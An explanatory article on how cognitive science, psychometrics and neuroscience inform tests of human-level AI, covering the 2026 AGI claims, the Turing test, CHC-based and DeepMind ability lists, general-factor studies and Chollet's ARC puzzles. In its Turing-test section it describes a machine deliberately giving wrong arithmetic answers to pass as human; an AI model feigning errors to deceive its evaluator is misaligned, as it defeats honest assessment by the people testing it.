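# Designing tests of human-level intelligence with cognitive science and neuroscience

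## What a test of human-level intelligence is meant to settle

A test of human-level intelligence is a set of tasks to find out whether a machine can think as broadly and as well as a person. Computer scientists have proposed such tests since 1950. Many borrow from the sciences of the human mind, above all psychology, which has measured people's mental abilities for more than a century. The tests are meant to detect what is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the breadth and competence of human thinking. Authors differ on how capable a system must be to qualify, and in September 2026 this became a matter of public dispute.

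OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on X that AGI had arrived. Astra was trained on about 100,000 Nvidia chips, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, pointed this out on September 10 in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and added that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

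Brockman acknowledged the vagueness, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, he spoke of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes both remarks from the trade site The New Stack. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted just before the launch, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but it had not turned out that way.

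AGI has many definitions. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In March, Huang proposed his own test, the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention it in September. Another common definition requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that, by that standard, AGI had "absolutely" not arrived. He had just asked an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds instead that AGI came years ago with the first large language models, because they could do things outside their direct training. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers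 who took up the term early, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

These people mostly agree about what the models can do, but disagree about what should count as human-level intelligence. No test can settle which meaning of the term is right, but a test can specify one meaning precisely enough that a claim using it could turn out to be false. The September statements did not specify a meaning that precisely.

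### Why exam scores stopped answering the question

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Researchers then need a harder one.

Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan and colleagues published in January 2025, was one of the harder tests. It consists of expert-level questions from many disciplines, and the best score on the full set was 8%. The score was low partly because they had screened out questions that the leading models of the day could answer. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 57.2% with tools, according to the AGI Society. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, also with tools. Tools such as web search make the exam easier, and the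 early 2025 models had none, so the scores are not fully comparable. Even so, the rise is very large for less than two years.

Both scores are hard to interpret as evidence about human-level intelligence. The 8% looked far below human performance, but an ordinary adult would also have scored next to nothing, because hardly anyone has expert knowledge in more than one or two of the subjects. The 74.2% is presumably more than any single person could reach, but that does not mean the model can do whatever a person can. The exam can still be used to rank machines against each other, but it never showed how a machine compares with a person.

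Psychologists call an unobservable property that a test is meant to measure a construct. One example is working memory, the capacity to hold a few things in mind while using them. Construct validity is the degree to which the test score reflects that property. When a person does well in a graduate chemistry exam, we infer that she can also follow a story, learn a card game and remember this morning's conversation, though the exam covered none of these. The inference is safe because these abilities occur together in people, but they may not in machines. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes two examples from IBM. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. The question-answering system Watson defeated two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* but missed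 a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered.

A claim about AGI involves both the breadth and the level of a system's abilities, which can vary separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser notes, whereas the first language models were general but barely articulate.

### Human-level and human-like

A machine is human-level at a task if it does as well as people do, whatever method it uses. It is human-like if it produces the same pattern of answers, errors or internal processes as people, whether or not the answers are correct. A machine can easily have one of these properties without the other.

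Adams and colleagues suggest testing machines with a version of a classic puzzle from child psychology. While Sam is in the room, Ben puts a red ball in a red box. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and Sam comes back. The task is to say where Sam thinks the ball is. An adult says the red box, and a machine that is human-level at this kind of reasoning must say so too. Most three-year-olds say the blue box, because that is where the ball is. So a program built to model a three-year-old's mind fails as a model if it answers correctly.

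A machine and a person can also give equally good answers without being alike. Some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language in humans is a separate faculty. Musser reports that, according to Agüera y Arcas, language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. A model and a mathematician might solve the same equations while differing completely in how that ability is connected to their other abilities.

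The two properties need different tests. To show that a machine is human-level, an examiner needs tasks with right answers, or at least better and worse ones, and a measurement of how well people do on them. To show that it is human-like, the examiner needs to know which mistakes people make on which items, and perhaps how long they take or what happens in their brains. A question that every adult gets right is of little use for this, because it leaves no errors to compare. The claims of September 2026 were about level, but likeness is indirectly relevant to them. If a machine reaches its answers much as people do, there is more reason to expect it to handle untried tasks as people would.

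### From the imitation game to the 2012 roadmap

The oldest well-known test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing found the question of whether machines can think too ill-defined to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to find out which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the simpler version that became known as the Turing test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person.

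Turing also expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. These figures made his proposal more definite than either announcement of 2026.

Turing's imitation game rewards a machine for resembling a human. In one of his specimen dialogues, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before adding 34,957 to 70,764, then gives 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. A machine can therefore lose because it is too good at a task, or win because the interrogator asks easy questions. The game also covers only typed conversation. In a Stratechery interview with Brockman, the interviewer assumed that AI had learned to talk like a human long ago, yet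 the two still argued about what AGI means.

Researchers returned to the problem more systematically around 2008. John Laird and Pat Langley organized two workshops on evaluating human-level AI, in Ann Arbor late that year and in Tempe in early 2009. Participants in another workshop, in Knoxville in October 2009, began a roadmap that Adams and colleagues published in *AI Magazine* in 2012. Its goal came from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who had argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks that people do for pay. This is close to OpenAI's charter, but Nilsson wanted a general system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a collection of special-purpose programs that together did the work.

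The roadmap draws on developmental psychology. One axis of its map follows Jean Piaget's stages of childhood, from the infant who learns to reach and crawl to the adolescent who can reason about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children gain from other people and from the tools of their culture. The authors spread seven "scenarios" across this map, each pairing tasks with an environment, because a task means little without its setting. For example, software that could steer a car across a desert needed considerable rethinking before it could drive in a city. The authors wanted environments that change and contain other agents, with no fixed library of objects for the machine to rely on. They also required that programmers not have to rewrite the machine for each new task.

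| Scenario | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many different games, some of them unknown to its builders, from picture, sound and score |
| Virtual preschool | Solve the puzzle of Sam and the ball; learn to build a block pyramid faster when a teacher adds spoken instruction |
| Robot preschool | Stand up straight after a teacher has moved its body into a pose, then repeat the pose |
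| Reading comprehension | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass the children's own assessments |
| Story and scene comprehension | Watch a film sequence and retell it in words, or turn a story into a film sequence |
| School learning | Attend a real high-school class as an avatar and progress from simple textbook problems to advanced ones |
| Wozniak test | Enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make the householder a cup of coffee |

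The last scenario is named after Steve Wozniak of Apple, who had doubted that a robot could ever do it. The first uses games the system has not seen before, as interactive benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 now do.

The authors also listed 14 areas of competency, including memory, attention, planning, emotion and social interaction, to keep the tasks from clustering around whatever an environment makes easy. They saw that one obvious way to cheat would be to write a separate narrow program for each task and add a switch that picks the right one. To counter this, they preferred broad families of tasks in settings not fixed in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool rather than a particular one. Many of the areas also involve learning, so even a switch would have to choose among programs that could learn a great deal by themselves.

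The weak part of Adams and colleagues' proposal is its scoring. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that good performance across several scenarios in 25% of the competency areas would be interesting progress, 50% would be very substantial progress, and 90% would let the builders say they were almost there. Learning is one of the 14 areas, and 90% of 14 is about 13, so a machine that learned nothing could count as almost there if it did well in all the others. They presented the proposal cautiously, calling the list of competencies intuitive and probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence, and leaving precise metrics to later work.

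### What the designers of a test have to decide

Three sciences can help with what the roadmap left open. Psychometricians study how people differ in their abilities and what can be inferred from test scores about those differences. They follow Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who in 1905 compared French schoolchildren with the norm for their age, and Lewis Terman, whose intelligence quotient of 1916 divides mental age by actual age and multiplies the result by 100. An eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old scores 125. A machine has no age group, so somebody must choose the people to compare it with. Experimental psychologists study how the mind works by changing one feature of a task and watching how the answers change. For example, if Sam stays in the room and sees Ben move the ball, the right answer changes, and a child or a machine that has memorized "the red box" will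 now be wrong. Neuroscientists study the brain by recording its activity and by examining the effects of injuries, such as those that take away language but spare mathematics.

Anyone who builds a test of human-level intelligence has to make six decisions, whether or not they draw on cognitive science and neuroscience. The example of the coffee-making robot illustrates each one.

1. The abilities. Making coffee in a strange house takes vision, planning, conversation and a steady grip all at once. A robot that fails may lack any one of them, so a designer who wants to know which must test them separately as well.
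2. The tasks. Success in one kitchen is an anecdote. The designer has to say how many kitchens the robot will visit and how unusual they may be.
3. The controls. A robot with a stored database of coffee makers might do well without understanding any of them. Adams and colleagues suggest incomplete equipment: a drip pot still works without its top, and a percolator does not.
4. The human comparison. The same authors have ten-year-olds in mind, with about a week of being shown and practicing in various homes. Adults who have made coffee every morning for thirty years would set a different standard.
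5. The scoring. The examiner can record only whether a cup arrives, or also count the minutes, the questions to the householder, and the collisions with furniture and pets.
6. The threshold. Suppose that the ten-year-olds succeed in 95 kitchens out of 100 and the robot in 91. Somebody has to have decided beforehand whether that is human level, and whether a robot that makes excellent coffee but does not notice that it has knocked on the wrong door has passed.

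## Choosing which mental abilities to test

Adams and colleagues drew up the 14 areas of competency in their roadmap by intuition. Psychologists work more systematically by giving many tests to many people, seeing which scores rise and fall together, and inferring which abilities lie behind the scores. Two groups have recently used psychology to list what an AGI should be able to do, one led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the other at Google DeepMind. Each list has ten entries, but the groups disagree even on whether speed is a mental ability.

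### How psychologists mapped human abilities

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Later researchers found the same in many populations and cultures, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The table below gives invented results for a large group of adults on six tests. In mental rotation, a person picks out the rotated version of a shape. In paper folding, they work out what a flat pattern will look like when folded. In the digit tests, they repeat a string of numbers in order or in reverse. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other.

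| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Mental rotation | Paper folding | Digits forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.7 | | | | |
| Mental rotation | 0.4 | 0.4 | | | |
| Paper folding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | | |
| Digits forward | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| Digits backward | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

All the correlations are positive, which psychologists call a positive manifold. They are highest between the two verbal tests, between the two spatial tests and between the two digit tests. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for explaining such a table with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. Suppose that a general factor accounts for 40% of the variation in people's scores on each test, and that a verbal, spatial or memory factor accounts for another 30%. Vocabulary and mental rotation share only the general factor, so they correlate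 at 0.4. Vocabulary and general knowledge also share the verbal factor, so they correlate at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The remaining 30% of the variation on each test is specific to that test or due to chance. Real tables are much less tidy, and researchers have to judge how many factors to keep and what to call them.

If the battery contained several vocabulary tests, they would form a tighter cluster inside the verbal one. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges the results of a century of such studies in three levels. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes it as probably the most widely recognized model of intelligence. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as knowing the meanings of words or finding the rule behind a series. The middle level contains 17 broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, four kinds of acquired knowledge, five abilities tied to the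 senses, three kinds of memory, three kinds of speed, and the control of movement. The top level is general intelligence, or *g*, which typically accounts for 35 to 50% of the variation in scores on a battery of IQ tests.

Psychologists disagree about what *g* is. Some think it has a cause, such as how fast or efficiently a brain processes information. Others regard it as a summary of many skills that help one another develop or draw on overlapping processes. Some prefer network models that have no general factor. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, held that it is not a psychological process. Researchers can study memory in a single person, but they can find *g* only in the differences between people.

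Factor analysis identifies abilities from how people's test scores vary together. If all adults get full marks on a test, their scores do not vary and so cannot correlate with anything. An ability that all healthy adults share equally therefore does not show up in a factor analysis, however much they depend on it. This matters little when psychologists compare people with each other, but a machine may lack such an ability.

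### Ten domains from CHC theory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can think at least as broadly and as well as a well-educated adult, the standard that the economist Basil Halperin later applied. The paper turns CHC theory into a test of this standard, with help from co-author Kevin McGrew, who has done much to develop the theory. The test merges some of the theory's broad abilities and omits touch and bodily movement, leaving ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. The scores in the table date from October 2025.

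| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt | 0% | 7% |
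| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a draft novel read the day before | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the center of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
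| Speed | Name the color of an image as quickly as possible | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total rose by 30 points in two years. Ten of these came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and zero out of four for accurate retrieval because they frequently made things up. One sample question is about Napoleon's winning strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

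In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for these two models, so the 57% does not measure GPT-6 Astra or its rivals. Anyone could produce newer scores, because the framework is a set of task descriptions with examples. A grader checks a system against them by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the framework to last longer than a fixed set of questions, but accept that different graders may arrive at different totals.

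Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about what they call capability contortions, in which a system's strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For example, an engineer can paste an entire codebase or a long record of earlier conversations into a language model's context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, and the model will seem to remember them. They count this as working memory standing in for long-term memory, and expect it to fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a web search can hide a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training.

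"A Definition of AGI" bases its ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence, but the theory does not determine how much each should count. The paper weights them equally and acknowledges that this is a choice. A system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory, so the paper recommends reporting the ten scores separately. Some of the smaller weights within each ability are just as debatable. Planning counts for 1% of the total, as does adapting to a changed rule, while reaction times and other tests of speed count for 10%.

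### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider range of research: laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thinking. These methods can identify an ability even if healthy people hardly differ in it. For example, when a patient loses the power to recognize faces, a neurologist learns that face recognition is a separate ability.

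Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, learning, memory, reasoning, generation, attention, metacognition and executive functions. Generation means producing speech, text or actions. Attention is the ability to concentrate on what matters and still notice something unexpected. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as whether one is guessing or certain. Executive functions keep behavior directed at a goal and include planning, suppressing an inappropriate response and switching to a new approach. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they use several of the basic ones at once.

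An appendix divides the ten faculties further. Under memory, for example, it lists remembering to buy milk when one gets to the store, and forgetting, since a system that never discards outdated information will retrieve the wrong things. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but they note that researchers still have to demonstrate this link. They propose comparing each system's results with the range of human scores, but report no scores for real systems.

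| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Motor skill | Left out, apart from moving a mouse pointer | Part of generation |
| Social cognition | Spread over other domains; understanding what others believe is worth 2% | A faculty of its own |
| Metacognition | No domain; not making things up is worth 4% | A faculty of its own |
| Attention | Part of reasoning and working memory | A faculty of its own |
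| Learning | Mainly the storage of new memories | A faculty with six varieties, including learning by watching others |
| Speed | A domain worth 10% | To be measured for every faculty, but not a faculty |
| Creativity | Not named, though tests of producing many ideas cover part of it | Not a faculty, though mental flexibility covers part of it |
| Touch and smell | Left out | Described as useful, but not worked out |

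Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on a system's hardware and network connection, not just its mental abilities. They leave out creativity because creative work has to be both new and good, and judges disagree about what is good, especially when the work resembles nothing they have seen. They also leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how readily it takes risks. Propensities matter a great deal for safety, but a reckless system could still think as well as a person.

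The choice of list can change how well a system scores on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the human division into working memory and long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind drop it because it may be peculiar to the brain. They want to know how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. They also evaluate a system together with its built-in tools, so an assistant that saves every conversation to a file and looks up the relevant passage when it needs one might have an excellent memory by their standard. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the file a workaround. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system may search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches.

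### The 2026 hackathon

Burnell and colleagues found good tests for some faculties, such as perception and problem solving, but large gaps elsewhere. In a blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), DeepMind announced a contest to fill those gaps. It ran from March 17 to April 16 on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Entrants designed tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), a post by one entrant, the contest was needed because existing benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognized an old one.

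Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, was one of the winners in executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two makers, describes the games. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to abandon the earlier plan. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", but decided that it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

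In the battle games, the player has three creatures and must discover which of the opponent's creatures each one beats. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal matchup on its third turn, but then rechecked the inferior ones for about ten turns. By the time it committed to the ideal one, the rules had reversed, and it failed to adapt. Five human testers found these games trivial.

Models make mistakes in these games that few adults would make. But five testers are too few for a human baseline, and it is unclear which weak ability causes the mistakes. The designer suggests that Qwen3-30B lacked both the working memory to remember what had worked and the flexibility to change its strategy. A test that isolated executive functions would have to separate the two, for instance by showing the model a list of its earlier results on every turn. The designer also doubts that success in such games predicts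 success at real work, and finds it odd to say that a language model has cognitive abilities.

One proposed test of metacognition lets a model answer a question or decline, and makes it bet money on the choice. If the payoffs are set correctly and the model is trying to maximize its average winnings, an examiner can calculate the confidence implied by the bet. Simply asking the model how confident it is may reveal only how it has learned to talk about confidence.

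Critics called one of the four overall winning entries "blatant AI slop", according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The site is a weak source, and a badly written entry could still contain useful tasks. In November, Google started another Kaggle hackathon along with a 544-prompt benchmark, which Kelly (2026) introduced in *Humanity's First Exam*. Its subject is the reliability of language models, which is not one of the ten faculties.

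### Practice, novelty and the limits of human tests

The map of human mental abilities shows how abilities vary among people, who all have similar brains. Machines do not have this kind of brain, so abilities that occur together in people may occur separately in machines, and a test may then not measure the ability it is named after.

This can happen even in people, if they practice enough. Gignac and Szodorai cite two college students who trained themselves to repeat strings of digits. Most adults can repeat about seven. After about 250 hours of practice, the students reached 68 and 82, and one later reached 106. Other researchers have found that training with digits does not even improve memory for letters, so an examiner who gave the students only this test would wrongly conclude that they had superhuman memories.

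Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to reach novel goals, and achievement as what someone has attained in a particular field through instruction or practice. Psychologists restrict access to many IQ tests because familiarity with the questions makes the results less valid, but developers often train AI systems on questions similar or identical to those in the test. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was far less evidence of intelligence. They were judging older systems, but their distinction still applies to any system that may have been trained on the test questions or similar ones.

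Both lists include safeguards against this. Burnell and colleagues want unpublished test questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions to see whether a system still succeeds. These measures make it harder to pass by memorizing answers, but they do not show that tasks grouped under one heading measure the same ability in a machine.

### Looking for a general factor in machines

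Researchers can look for a general factor in AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did so with 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Models that scored well on one benchmark tended to score well on the others, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. They called this factor "artificial general achievement" rather than artificial general intelligence because the benchmarks resembled each other more than the parts of an IQ test do, which probably inflated the 66% figure, and because true general intelligence should also be evident in spatial tasks.

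Later studies also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. It concludes that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with results on all five of his core benchmarks, one dimension explained 90% of the variation.

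Part of the difference between these percentages comes from the method. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, including some that is specific to individual tests. For the invented table above, this method would give 55%, although the general factor accounts for only 40%.

A more serious problem is that AI models are not a random sample. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores on different tests correlate. Spelling and high-jump scores would correlate in the same way among children aged four to fourteen, because older children tend to do better at both. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the 90% fell to 77%, so the trend does not explain everything. But the models have also learned from overlapping text, and their developers try to do well on the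 same well-known benchmarks. Either could produce a general factor even if the models had no general ability.

Krakauer also found signs that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length appeared. He acknowledges that this evidence is suggestive at best, since the first group has eight models and the second only four.

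Once the general dimension is removed from the scores, competition mathematics correlates positively with graduate-level science questions, and grade-school arithmetic with programming. CHC theory would instead group both kinds of mathematics under quantitative knowledge. If the pattern holds in larger samples, it would be direct evidence that the human grouping of abilities does not fit language models. Krakauer reads the mostly negative correlations between the remainders as a sign of specialization, but they are partly a mathematical effect of removing the general dimension. When five scores contribute about equally to that dimension, their remainders add up to nearly zero, so the average correlation between them has to be around −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that stay positively correlated are therefore better evidence than the negative average.

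None of these studies could have discovered the most striking result of Hendrycks and colleagues, the score of zero for long-term memory storage, because the benchmarks did not test it. Even if they had, a test on which every model scores zero cannot correlate with other tests, just like a test that every adult passes. A list of abilities based only on differences between models would therefore omit any ability they all lack. The list of human abilities also has gaps, but examiners can use it to test for an ability that no machine has yet.

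Gignac and Szodorai propose using "AGI" in a psychological sense, to mean whatever makes the scores of different AI systems rise and fall together. They point out that AGI could then exist among very weak systems, just as researchers have found general factors in dogs and orangutans. On that definition, nobody could say that GPT-6 Astra by itself had reached AGI, any more than they could identify *g* from one person's scores. The September announcements were about one company's system, so finding a general factor could not confirm or refute them.

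### Testing for generality instead

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that AI tests stop trying to measure intelligence. It identifies three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI and keeps only generality, the aim that a system should do well on many kinds of tasks. It drops stability, the belief that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and realism, the belief that intelligence is a real property that explains success. As evidence, it shows that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, do not necessarily rank higher on practical tasks or on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

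The paper by Dhar and colleagues illustrates its case with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in an underlying "athletic intelligence". Dhar and colleagues argue that no finite set of numbers could represent this intelligence, since the three sports make incompatible demands. But their definition of realism allows for several numbers, and three would be enough here, one for the robot's skill at each sport. The example is a good argument against reducing intelligence to one quantity, but a much weaker one against a profile of ten quantities.

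Dhar and colleagues want a system that fails only on the hardest tasks to count as more general than one with the same average score that fails on some trivial tasks. Their measure of generality uses a curve, ψ(h), which gives a system's average success on tasks of difficulty h. They calculate the spread S of each system's successes around their mean difficulty h̄, with S² = ∫(h − h̄)²ψ(h)dh, and define generality as 1/S.

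This formula gives an odd result when used alone. Suppose one machine solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, and another solves every task up to difficulty 2. S² is 1/12 for the weaker machine and 2/3 for the stronger one. The weaker machine therefore scores as 2.8 times as general, although the stronger one can do everything it can and more. An examiner would also have to report the difficulty each machine reaches.

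Dhar and colleagues, who also have to choose tasks, ask for a diverse and representative sample, drawn afresh for each evaluation. Their mathematical case for testing on many tasks assumes that future tasks will come from the same source. A sample of paid work would suit OpenAI's definition of AGI. To support a claim about human-level thinking, the sample has to represent what people can do with their minds, so a designer needs something like the two lists.

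The lists can be used to check that a test isn't missing any human ability, even if they are wrong about how machines work. Burnell and colleagues say their list covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They think some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and they note that machines already have abilities that humans lack, such as perceiving distances with laser pulses. The list can still be used for this check despite these differences.

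The fit matters more when an examiner infers untested abilities from tested ones. A psychologist can give a person two spatial puzzles and predict their score on a third, because thousands of earlier results show that scores on such puzzles correlate in people. An examiner testing a machine needs to try many more tasks under each heading and check that scores on them correlate across systems. If a model finds its way through every maze but cannot recognize a rotated shape, its average score for visual processing predicts neither result.

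## Testing how efficiently a system learns something new

The student who learned to repeat 82 digits reached that score after about 250 hours of practice. Developers can raise a machine's score on almost any task in the same way, with far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built his theory around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill is merely a product of intelligence, and that programmers can also produce it by building knowledge of a task into a machine or by training it on a huge number of examples. With no limit on either, the machine may become highly skilled at many tasks and still be unable to cope with a new one.

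Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In simplified symbols:

*I* = average over the tasks of (*S* × *D*) / (*P* + *E*)

*S* is the skill the system reaches. *D* is how much the test situations differ from the ones it practiced on. *P* is the relevant knowledge it started with, which Chollet calls its priors, and *E* is the experience it needed. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes much the same ratio in words, as the speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure.

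Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new card game and *P* is 5 for both, but one needed 5 units of experience and the other needed 95. The first is ten times as intelligent on this task, although their play afterwards would look the same. If the test only repeats situations from practice, *D* is zero, so both systems get an intelligence score of zero.

Chollet's full formula expresses these quantities in terms of the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general procedure can calculate those lengths. A practical test has to control these quantities instead. It can assume as little knowledge as possible, allow very little practice and make every task different.

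### Core knowledge and the grid puzzles

Every test requires some prior knowledge. Answering a question in English requires knowing English, and understanding a picture of a key requires having seen keys and locks. Chollet wanted people and machines to start from the same knowledge, so he limited the required knowledge to what the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge. This is the understanding of objects, agents, number and space that infants show very early. Researchers infer it mainly from how long babies look at surprising events. People everywhere have it, whatever their schooling, so a test that relies on it gives no culture an advantage. Programmers can also build it into a machine without giving away the answers.

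Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on colored grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the first pair of an invented puzzle of this type, a green square and a smaller green U stand on a black background, and afterwards the inside of the square is yellow. The rule could be to fill squares, to fill the larger shape, or to fill whatever is completely enclosed. In the second pair, a small, irregular green ring stands next to a large C, and only the inside of the ring turns yellow, which rules out the first two possibilities. The new grid contains three outlines, one with a gap one cell wide. The solver has to draw the whole answer and leave that outline empty.

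The puzzle requires an understanding of inside and outside, but no words, numerals or facts. A solver gains little by memorizing the answer, because the next puzzle has a different rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people need on average about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, a version from March 2025 whose puzzles combine several rules or steps. Chollet and Mike Knoop started the foundation to run the benchmarks and an annual contest.

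The puzzles lasted unusually long as a benchmark. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of them by trying combinations of handwritten operations. Language models improved at nearly everything else over the next four years but remained poor at these puzzles until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

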